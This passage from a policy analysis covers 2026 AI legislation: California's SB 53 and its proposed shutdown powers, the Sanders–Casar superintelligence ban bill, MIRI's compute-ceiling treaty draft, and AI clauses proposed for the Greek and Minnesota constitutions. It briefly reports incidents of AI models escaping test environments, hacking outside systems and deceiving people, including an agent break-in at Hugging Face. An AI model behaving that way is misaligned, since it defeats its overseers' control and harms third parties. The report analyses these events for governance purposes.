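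*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench mistakes, while late ones leave people exposed. Cuéllar and Singer, who worked on the 2025 report, are among the paper's thirteen authors, so they are partly assessing their own idea. The idea is sensible, but it depends on the state getting the evidence, and in the summer of 2026 the state had no legal right to a report on the most informative incident so far.

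### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates a dedicated office inside the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

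The federal government has instead asked companies to cooperate, through voluntary early access to their models under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. This is more useful than SB 53 in one respect, because SB 53 lets a company publish its risk assessment on the day of release and does not require any state official to test the model. But a developer can refuse early access without losing any licence. When the federal government wanted to restrict two Anthropic models that same month, it had to use export controls.

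Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money. His executive order can't override a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when California was planning to extend it.

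The act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Office of Emergency Services may let companies follow a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as the act's own. Executive Order 14409 is unlikely to qualify as such a standard because it concerns early access to models, not incidents.

Wiener has offered SB 53 as a model for the whole country, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), published by the Washington advocacy group ARI, argues against this. ARI points out that California passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct an outdated definition fairly easily, while Congress is much slower. It argues that a federal version would need an agency with the power to set standards, and a duty not to release models that pose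 unreasonable catastrophic risks. SB 1047 contained such a duty.

### The shutdown duty returns

On 18 November 2026 the state published new recommendations that go well beyond SB 53. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Under the recommendations, the state itself would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would also need a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order them to do so immediately in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

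Four experts advised on the report: Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Jason Goldman, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Only Hadfield had reviewed the 2025 draft. The four advised after the incidents, with evidence that the first group did not have, and their report recommends the shutdown ability that Newsom's veto had blocked two years earlier.

Part of the checking system is already law. Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The emergency shutdown power and the cap still need legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will decide whether to sign it.

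## Proposals to ban superintelligence until it can be controlled

California's new recommendations would let the state cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to forbid. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently outlaw superintelligence in the United States, pause work on advanced models and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. British lawmakers have a bill with a similar aim, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

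Sanders had announced the plan three weeks earlier, citing the break-in at Hugging Face. More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the break-in, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

### From a six-month pause to a ban with conditions

In 2023 more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. No leading laboratory paused. The request also had a weakness, because a six-month pause could end before anyone learned how to make the next model safe.

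The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, set two conditions instead of a time limit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. Both conditions must be met before the ban is lifted, but meeting them does not oblige anyone to lift it. The statement does not name a body to judge when scientists agree, which is hard to determine.

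The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. This range shows that the worry is not confined to one party. It is weaker evidence of agreement on a law, since people can sign a thirty-word statement for very different reasons. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

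The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 kept both conditions as part of a longer programme. Its signers, again including Bannon and Rice, also wanted off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human direction or resist shutdown. The declaration would therefore ban some systems whether or not they count as superintelligent, and Sanders and Casar's bill takes the same approach.

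However, they did not adopt the two conditions. Their ban on superintelligence has no end date and no test for lifting it, and only the pause is temporary.

| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the ban or pause |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months passing |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not before scientific consensus and public buy-in |
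| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Developing superintelligence, and some dangerous designs | For superintelligence, the same two conditions |
| Sanders and Casar's ban, 2026 | Superintelligence, and systems with warning signs of it | Only a new law |
| Sanders and Casar's pause, 2026 | Work on advanced models | A staffed department with clear rules |

Sanders had proposed a conditional ban before. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers, a condition that is at least easy to check.

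### What Sanders and Casar would prohibit

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if it exceeds "human cognitive performance" at most tasks or in most fields, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip people of power. Under the sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system only had to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition would have covered what many researchers call artificial general intelligence.

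A further ban covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get round restrictions to hack into computers;
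- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and using it only inside the company would count as deploying it.

The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the threshold the EU uses for models with systemic risk. It would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, Stan reports. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A new board would give the department scientific and technical advice.

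Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, which in American law usually means the person knew of a serious risk and ignored it. An executive who suspected that a model could deceive people and kept it running could therefore face criminal penalties without having wanted a deceptive model.

The federal bill's precursor ban goes much further than California's SB 53, as the OpenAI incident shows. The agents displayed at least two of the listed traits, hacking and deception, but OpenAI did not have to report the incident to California. Under the federal bill, OpenAI would have been breaking the law by possessing the model, even though it was only testing it. The main attraction of the ban, and the main complaint about it, is that it applies before a model has harmed anyone.

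### Defining something that does not exist

Suppose an examiner tests a model on 100 cognitive tasks, and it beats the average adult at 80 and the best human specialist at 30. The model is illegal if "human cognitive performance" means the average adult's, since it exceeds that in most tasks, but legal if the term means the best specialist's. The examiner could also change the result by choosing different tasks.

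Legislators have used this sort of language before, with less at stake. A 2025 Senate bill on preparing the US military for artificial general intelligence defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. That bill set up a committee to study the subject, which can be done with a vague definition, but a prosecutor seeking a prison sentence needs a much more precise one.

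Supporters of a ban usually compare it to the ban on human cloning. In 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that prohibited creating a person genetically identical to another, though nobody had yet done so. This shows that legislators can forbid something before it exists. The comparison is limited, however, because a model can become more capable in small steps without ever crossing a line as obvious as the one between a clone and any other person.

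The precursor list answers the objection better because evaluators can test whether a model hacks into a computer or gives useful help with a pathogen, while nobody can safely test whether it would succeed in disempowering humanity. The list also does not depend on how much computation went into training, so it could cover smaller models that SB 53 does not cover.

Its drawback is that the models people use now may already have the traits. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading laboratories have already built, and cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI used in research. Whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research is debatable, but the bill also prohibits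 the capacity to automate research, without any such qualifier.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. But a general-purpose model that helps design a drug can often write AI code too. Read literally, the ban on deception would also cover a poker program that bluffs, and a small deceptive model that a safety researcher trains to learn how to detect deception. Sanders and Casar could fix much of this by setting a capability threshold for each trait and exempting supervised research, but they would then need somebody to run the tests. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would set up a testing programme for advanced AI under the Secretary of Energy. Passing something like it first would give the ban a firmer basis, though supporters of a ban would say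 there is no time.

### A draft treaty with a ceiling on computation

The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its researchers published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. According to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were early proponents of the idea that self-improving AI could quickly outgrow human oversight.

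The draft would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, and any later training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 if they declared them and accepted monitoring. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with roughly twenty times the 10^24 limit. People could keep using existing models considered safe, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

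To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it to a declared site, where inspectors could check what it was being used for. Chips linked together to do one job would count as one cluster, even if they were in different buildings. Governments would also monitor the factories that make new chips.

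The 16-chip limit is based on how long a small cluster would take to break the training ceiling of 10^24 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them can do 1.6 × 10^16 and would reach the ceiling in about two years. Real training runs at perhaps half of the chips' top speed, so someone with an unregistered cluster just below the limit would need about four years. With 1,600 hidden chips it would take about two weeks, so inspectors would mainly need to find the larger clusters.

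Under the draft, if a country seemed to be cheating, others could ask for an inspection at short notice. If that failed, they could escalate from sanctions to sabotaging the project and, as a last resort, to military force. They could also act against countries that never joined. Enforcing the ban this way would avoid the Security Council veto that weakens nuclear inspections.

It also means a disagreement about a data centre could start a war. MIRI's researchers accept this risk because they think a superintelligence built anywhere with present methods would probably kill everyone. A government that put that risk of extinction at one in a hundred might reasonably fear the treaty more than the technology, especially if the country suspected of cheating had nuclear weapons.

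### Whether anyone could verify a halt

Inspectors can count chips, but better algorithms steadily reduce the number a developer needs. If the computation needed for a given capability fell to a third of its previous level each year, after three years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. That is more than GPT-4 needed, and inspectors counting chips would not detect the improvement.

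Under the draft treaty, the coalition could lower the ceiling, and members would also ban research that makes training much more efficient or undermines verification. Inspectors could interview researchers, and the treaty would protect whistleblowers. The research ban would be the hardest part to check, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm at home and test it on a few chips. It would also restrict what scientists may study and publish, a serious drawback in any country with a free press and free universities.

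A treaty doesn't need to catch everyone to be useful. Frontier laboratories employ many people and spend billions, and a secret group with a few hundred chips would have to do similar work without colleagues, conferences or customers. Verification would probably slow development a great deal, at least for some years, but it is much more doubtful that it could support a permanent ban, because the small group's task gets easier every year.

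Sanders and Casar's proposal would be easier to enforce within the United States than abroad. Their department could demand records, and American companies could not cite sovereignty to refuse an inspection, but the department could not inspect a laboratory in Shanghai.

### Whether one country's ban would hand the lead to another

President Trump made the case against a ban the day before the bill appeared. He told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". On this view, a domestic ban would stop American companies while Chinese ones caught up, and the United States would face the same dangerous technology without having its own.

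Sanders replied by pointing to Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The 1987 treaty bound both sides and let each inspect the other, and Reagan did not give up American missiles before negotiating it. Sanders's bill would also require the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the American ban would take effect whatever China did. Reagan's example therefore supports a treaty like MIRI's better than it supports this bill. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

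Supporters reply more strongly that winning the race is worthless if the winner can't control what it builds. A superintelligence that escaped from an American laboratory would harm Americans too. If they are right, a country makes itself safer by stopping, even if it stops alone, because fewer laboratories could then cause such an accident. The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer could control a superintelligence. Someone who thinks a careful American developer could do so, while a hurried Chinese one might use it to dominate everyone else, has a good reason to reject a unilateral ban.

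Trump's own figure of speech also slightly supports the other side, because a country with a large lead can pause briefly without losing it, and the pause in the bill might be short. The permanent ban would eventually erase any lead, so it needs China's agreement much more than the pause does. China called in Shanghai for AI to stay under human control, but it has not offered to let inspectors into its data centres.

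### What companies and the public say they want

Several heads of AI companies have said they would like to slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. In February, Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed too. By September, Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk were asking for more government oversight, while Trump resisted it. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives were urging the UN to act on the day the bill came out.

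A chief executive who offers to stop once everyone else has stopped is not supporting the bill, and gives up nothing until then. Anthropic used much the same reasoning to drop its own promise to pause. Some employees of these companies went further. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present path. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that favours a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

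Three public opinion polls on something close to a ban predate the bill. The AI Policy Institute and ControlAI, which both campaign for stricter rules, each commissioned one from YouGov. The Future of Life Institute published the third with its 2025 statement.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Whether regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence | 63% yes |
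| ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether to outlaw developing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

The results are consistent, but they are weak evidence of public support for this bill. Each sponsor wanted a particular answer and chose how the questions were worded. The 64% includes both people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe and people who never want it, and only the second group agrees with a permanent ban. Nobody in these surveys had to weigh the ban against Chinese competition, prison sentences or losing a model they use at work.

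Many Americans may also dislike AI for more immediate reasons. In a 2026 poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier. Sanders and Bannon were already allies against data centres, as Axios notes, so members of a coalition against AI do not have to agree about superintelligence.

### A narrower bill for the next Congress

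The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, was unlikely to pass from the start in a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and thought some Republicans might support it. Reason notes that the present bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. If METR is right that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, Casar will have to decide how much of this use of AI to forbid.

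## Constitutional amendments on AI in Greece and Minnesota

The Sanders and Casar bill will lapse when the Congress that received it ends, but a constitutional clause has no such end date. In 2026 Greece's government proposed a constitutional article requiring AI to serve people, and a bipartisan group of Minnesota lawmakers proposed adding a sentence to the state's constitution that would deny AI the right to free speech.

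Neither amendment is law. The Greek article has passed two votes and now depends on the next parliament. The Minnesota bill went to a committee in March 2026 and seems to have stayed there.

### One sentence on a list of thirty

Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis wrote to the MPs of New Democracy, Greece's governing conservative party, on 2 February 2026 with ideas for revising the constitution. By May the party had a list of 30 provisions to change, according to The Press Project, a Greek news site. Most deal with matters unrelated to technology, such as private universities, the dismissal of civil servants and postal voting. The AI clause came first on the list and was one sentence long.

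The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* gives the Greek clause in English. It begins "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", and the rest is about reducing AI's risks and using its advantages. The Greek text that parliament later voted on is slightly weaker. It has "so that" where the English has "ensuring", and it calls for using the advantages but not for realising them "fully".

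Mitsotakis told his MPs that the revision had to take care of the world their children would live in, and that the constitution should place this "great revolution" at the service of freedom and well-being. The Greek state uses new technology heavily. It has upgraded border surveillance and rebuilt the tax administration, and Greeks use one government platform for everything from divorces to football tickets. So the clause would matter in Greece even though no frontier developer is based there.

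Evripidis Stylianidis, the government's lead lawmaker on the revision, called the changes a long-term guardrail. Enikos's *Επιτροπή Αναθεώρησης Συντάγματος* (2026) reports the fuller case he made to the parliamentary committee on 16 June. He argued that AI can gather and exploit information at enormous speed, and that authoritarian centres of power could use that as a weapon. He wanted Greece to become the first country to name AI in its constitution. He said a constitutional provision would not be enough to deal with something that crosses borders, but he saw the clause as a direction to legislators, officials and judges.

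Stylianidis also proposed that the constitution provide for an independent authority to which citizens could complain if misuse of AI violated their rights. That would have been the most practical part of the plan, but the sentence that went to a vote does not mention an authority.

The opposition parties focused on the neighbouring articles. PASOK, the centre-left party, wanted Article 5 to cover more grounds of discrimination and to protect reproductive health. It also wanted Article 5A, on the right to information, to guarantee access to public documents and oblige the state to publish its acts without waiting for a request. SYRIZA, further to the left, also wanted wider protection against discrimination, and a new article on social media. It accused the government of exploiting the revision for its own ends and refused to agree to it. Enikos's summary of the session lists no rival wording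 on AI from either party. PASOK's rule on public documents would still probably do more for public oversight of AI than the government's clause, because citizens can't challenge a program if the state has never disclosed that it uses one.

### Why 180 votes mattered

Revising the Greek constitution takes two successive parliaments, each with 300 members. The first decides which articles to open for revision, in two votes at least a month apart. After an election, the next parliament decides what those articles will contain. The majority it needs depends on how the first parliament voted.

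| Votes in favour in the present parliament | Votes needed in the next parliament |
|---|---|
| 180 or more | 151 |
| 151 to 179 | 180 |
| 150 or fewer | None, because the article stays closed |

Three-fifths of the members therefore have to agree at one stage or the other, and the opposition can influence which.

On 27 July 2026, the AI clause, now called Article 5B, received 161 votes in favour and 94 against, with 39 members answering "present", according to the broadcaster Skai's *Χωρίς συναίνεση η πρώτη ψηφοφορία για τη Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). Skai reported 161 in favour, 95 against and 37 "present" in the second vote on 16 September. The clause fell 19 votes short of 180 both times, so the next parliament can adopt it only with 180 votes.

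Answering "present" meant declining to take a position for the time being, according to Skai. Chariatis (2026), in *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*, reported for HuffPost Greece that PASOK answered "present" on the articles it thinks parliament should revise, while the other opposition parties voted against. If 19 of the members who answered "present" had voted in favour in each vote, the clause would have passed the higher threshold.

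PASOK had a sound tactical reason to hold back. If the amendment had won 180 votes, the next government could have settled the wording with 151, perhaps all from its own MPs. Now a government with 151 seats will need 29 more votes and will have to make concessions to get them. PASOK's Panagiotis Doudonis had said in June that the aim should be the largest possible majorities in the next parliament (Skai).

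The previous revision shows what an opposition risks by agreeing early. In early 2019 more than 180 members of parliament voted to open the article on electing the president to revision. SYRIZA, then in government, wanted a popular vote if parliament could not agree on a candidate. New Democracy won the election that summer and changed the article to let parliament choose the president by a simple plurality.

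Voters must elect the next parliament by mid-2027. Mareta (2026), in *Greece is revising its constitution*, confirmed in late October that all the proposals were on hold until that parliament is in place.

### What a judge could do with the clause

Any Greek court must refuse to apply a law that conflicts with the constitution, so a clause on AI could in principle have real force. That force would depend on the kind of clause. A statement of aims sets out the country's values for legislators and judges. A duty on the state requires public bodies to do something, and a court can check whether they did. A right is something a person can claim in court.

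Suppose the tax authority uses a program that compares what businesses declare with how much electricity they use. A woman who runs a guesthouse on Naxos declares no guests from November to March. This winter her mother is ill and has moved in, so the heating stays on. The program gives her a high score for undeclared income and freezes her business account. When she phones, the official who answers can see the score but not the reasons for it.

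If Article 5B is a statement of aims, it helps her only where the tax law is unclear. If the law requires "a reasoned decision", for example, the authority might argue that a score is a reason, and a judge could cite Article 5B to reject that argument. But if the law plainly allows a freeze on the score alone, Article 5B wouldn't help her, and she would have to rely on older protections, such as the constitutional right to a hearing before an authority acts against someone, or on EU law.

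If Article 5B imposes a duty on the state, she could challenge the program itself. She might ask the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, to annul the decision that introduced it because nobody had checked how often it was wrong. If the judges agreed, every freeze based on the program would be open to challenge. But the ministry could return two months later with a ten-page risk assessment, and the judges would have trouble rejecting it as inadequate because the clause doesn't specify how much the state must reduce a risk.

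If it is a right, she could go to court over her own account, demand an explanation and ask for a person who can lift the freeze, and she might also claim damages. Since 2001 the Greek constitution has also applied its rights between private parties where they suit such relations. A right might therefore give a claim to a guest whose bank used similar software, while a duty that binds only the state would not.

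The clause is best read as a statement of aims. Its subject is artificial intelligence, which can't owe a duty or appear in court, and it names nobody who must act or who may bring a claim. Stylianidis goes a little further, describing it as a direction to legislators, officials and judges, and a bold court could use that reading to find that the state has a duty.

Greek judges have boldly applied a broad constitutional clause before. The 1975 constitution made environmental protection a duty of the state, in fairly general language, and the Council of State used it to annul approvals for large projects, including a scheme to divert the river Acheloos. Parliament did not add that environmental protection was also everyone's right until 2001. This is the best precedent for the government's AI clause, although the draft clause does not explicitly give the state the duty to act, as the environmental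 article did.

The two aims in the clause can also conflict. The tax authority would say that catching evaders serves the prosperity of society, while the guesthouse owner would say that freezing an innocent person's account harms her freedom. Both would be right, and a judge could not tell from the clause alone which aim should take priority.

Another item on New Democracy's May list could weaken the clause further. It would let the president, the cabinet or parliament ask a special court to review a bill after parliament had passed it but before it became law. If the court found the bill constitutional, every other court would have to accept that ruling. A government could then have its law on tax software cleared under Article 5B before the program froze any accounts, and the judge on Naxos could not reconsider whether the law was constitutional.

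The clause is a very weak means of keeping AI under human control. It does not require that anyone be able to direct a system, stop it or reverse what it did. A fully automatic tax office that nobody could overrule would arguably satisfy it, as long as revenue rose and most people were better off.

### Vague, rushed and partisan

Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, writing in To Vima, warned that naming AI in the constitution could be a symbolic gesture and said he wanted enforceable obligations instead. Komaitis argued that people should be able to challenge decisions that AI shapes, and that humans should remain legally and politically responsible for those decisions. He also wanted independent bodies to be able to audit the systems, the state to actively prevent bias, and human judgement to remain decisive where a decision can change somebody's life. Because companies outside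 Greece, or even the EU, build many of the systems that states use, he wanted ways to hold private suppliers responsible too.

The government argues that a constitution sets a direction and ordinary laws supply the detail. Greece already has much of that detail in the EU's AI Act. This argument fairly describes how constitutions work, but it does not explain why the clause has to be so general. None of Komaitis's obligations depends on a particular technology. For example, a rule that an official must answer for an automated decision would have made sense in 1975 and probably still would in 2075.

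Eftychis Pallikaris, a technology columnist, complained that the clause got an "express" debate and that hardly anyone noticed (Pallikaris (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). Members voted on it together with 32 other proposals. The government could point to the committee session in June and to the debate that the next parliament must still hold, but the voting figures support Pallikaris. In July, the AI clause and the articles on property and housing each got 161 votes in favour, and the articles on journalism and universities each got 160. All of them got 93 or 94 votes against. Members seem to have voted on the government's package as a whole, so the count is almost no evidence of what they think of AI.

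Mareta objects to the revision as a whole, arguing that it writes the governing party's programme into the constitution, for example by entrenching a balanced budget. Mareta also says the government relied on the votes of a few far-right independents while other parties rejected the revision. PASOK's leader, Nikos Androulakis, accused Mitsotakis of "institutional deviation" (Ta Nea). The New Left party said the government wanted to distract people from scandals, according to The Press Project.

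Stylianidis answered that the government was following the constitution's procedure exactly, as parties had done since 1975 (Skai). That is a good reply to the charge about procedure, but it doesn't address Mareta's objection to what the government wants to entrench. A better reply is that no party can adopt any of these changes in the next parliament without 180 votes. The AI clause is also a poor example of partisan drafting, since its flaw is wording so mild that a government of any party could accept it.

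### Minnesota's sentence on free speech

Minnesota's constitution provides that "all persons may freely speak, write and publish their sentiments on all subjects". The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4114* (2026) would add a sentence under which this right "does not apply to artificial intelligence". The bill would have put the change to voters at the November 2026 general election.

Minnesota lawmakers introduced the amendment on AI speech on 4 March 2026 as part of a package, according to *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026). Another bill in the package would ban people under 18 from using AI chatbots, and a third would require businesses to tell customers when they are talking to an AI and offer a human instead. The amendment went to the Senate's Committee on Judiciary and Public Safety. There is no sign that it reached the ballot.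 If it did not, its supporters will need a new bill, because that legislature's term ends in January 2027.

An amendment in Minnesota needs a majority in both houses and then a majority of everyone who votes in the election, so a voter who leaves the question blank in effect votes no. This is a much lower barrier than in Greece, where an amendment needs a three-fifths majority and the approval of a second parliament.

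Senator Erin Maye Quade, one of the sponsors, cited a Florida lawsuit in support. The suit claimed that a chatbot made by Character.AI had played an active part in a teenager's suicide. The company argued that the free-speech clause of the US Constitution's First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote. A federal court ruled against the company on that point, and the parties later settled. Maye Quade asked whether people wanted to live in a state whose constitution would protect a "tech billionaire" who released such an app.

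The amendment would remove a defence that companies could use against laws controlling AI systems, though it would not itself control any system. This is useful because if a state ordered a developer to withdraw a chatbot or to change what it tells children, the developer might well argue that the order censors speech, and a judge could suspend the order for months while the case continued.

### People who speak through AI

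John Coleman of FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objected that AI is a tool people use to write and do research, not an independent speaker. Bomboy quotes him as saying that "the people who develop and use it retain their free speech rights". Coleman feared that lawmakers who exclude AI today could exclude another means of communication next. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that states normally use their constitutions to give citizens more freedom than federal law does, while this amendment would give them less.

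Maye Quade answers that the First Amendment protects human beings, and that AI programs are "platforms built by people". On this view nobody loses any rights, because AI programs never had any.

But if the amendment means only that AI itself has no right to free speech, Minnesota doesn't need it. The constitution already gives the right to "all persons", and a program is not a person. The company would be the one to invoke free speech in court, so the new sentence can do what its sponsors want only if it also applies to what a company expresses through AI. It is hard to see why it would not then apply to what an ordinary citizen expresses through AI.

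Suppose a retired teacher in Duluth who opposes a new mine gives an AI model two pages of notes, changes a few lines of the letter it produces and posts it under his own name. The city then fines him under a rule against unlabelled AI text on public matters. He would argue that the letter expresses his opinions, and the city would reply that a machine wrote the words and that the state's right to free speech "does not apply to artificial intelligence". The amendment does not define "artificial intelligence", so a judge would have to decide how much of the letter he needed to write himself for the right to cover it.

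The chatbot in the Florida case is different, because nobody at the company had chosen or even read the words it sent to the boy. A better draft could use that difference to provide that a company cannot claim free speech for words that no person selected, and that people keep all their rights in anything they choose to publish, whatever tool they used. A newspaper's chatbot that answers questions from the paper's own articles would still be a hard case.

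The ballot question makes the problem worse, because it would have asked whether the constitution should state that AI "does not have the right to free speech". Most people would probably agree, thinking of a machine that demands rights. But the sentence they would be adding to the constitution is broader than that, and it could harm the teacher.

### How little federal law would leave

The teacher would still have a defence. The First Amendment binds every state, and a state constitution can add to its protection but cannot reduce it. If the letter counts as his speech under federal law, the city's fine is invalid whatever Minnesota's voters decide. Character.AI could also keep citing the First Amendment in Minnesota.

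The amendment could therefore only remove protection that Minnesota gives beyond the federal minimum, and there may be none. In 1999, in a case about protesters in the Mall of America, the state's Supreme Court held that the state's free-speech clause was no broader than the First Amendment. The new sentence would change the outcome of very few cases unless Minnesota's judges later read the clause as protecting more speech than the First Amendment does.

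Federal judges will decide the larger question of whether chatbot output is protected speech, and they have barely begun. In an early ruling against Character.AI, the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, but did not hold that it never could be. The case settled, so no higher court has reviewed the point. A firm ruling that such output is unprotected would give Maye Quade most of what she wants in all fifty states, while the opposite ruling would make the Minnesota amendment almost useless.

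Congress could also intervene. In March 2026 the Trump administration proposed a national framework under which federal law would override many state laws on AI. The administration also wants the federal government to stop anyone from using AI to censor lawful political expression. Federal statutes also override state constitutions, so putting a rule in Minnesota's constitution would not protect it from Congress. The chatbot bills would be a more likely target than the amendment, which regulates nothing by itself.

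### Portugal, Chile and Geneva

Constitutions have dealt with new technology before, and Portugal's is probably the oldest relevant example. Its 1976 constitution has an article on the use of computers, written two years after the end of a dictatorship that had kept files on its citizens. The article gave people the right to learn what was recorded about them in "mechanographic" records, which were made with punched cards and similar machines. It also banned the state from giving each citizen a single national number.

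The right of access has lasted, though later revisions had to replace the old word for the records. The ban on a single number is also still in force, so when Portugal introduced an electronic identity card in the 2000s, the card had to carry separate numbers for identity, tax, social security and health. Some people would call this a nuisance left by a nervous parliament, while others would call it a protection that an ordinary majority would have given up for convenience.

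Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that scientific and technological development serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. This resembles the Greek clause, but the Chilean text also requires the law to especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, took the company Emotiv to court over a headset that recorded and stored his brain signals. The Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data.

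The Chilean case shows that one person can successfully use a constitutional clause on technology against a company within two years of the clause's adoption. This was possible partly because the clause names something definite, and partly because Chile's constitution already let individuals go to court over their mental integrity and privacy, rights the judges also relied on. A Greek plaintiff with only Article 5B would have neither advantage.

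In June 2023, about 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a right to digital integrity. It includes protection against abusive data processing, online security, the right to be forgotten and the right to a life offline. The right to a life offline comes closest to human control, because a person who can deal with the canton on paper or at a counter can get around a faulty program. But a cantonal constitution cannot override Swiss federal law and has little power over an AI company abroad.

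| Text | Status | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
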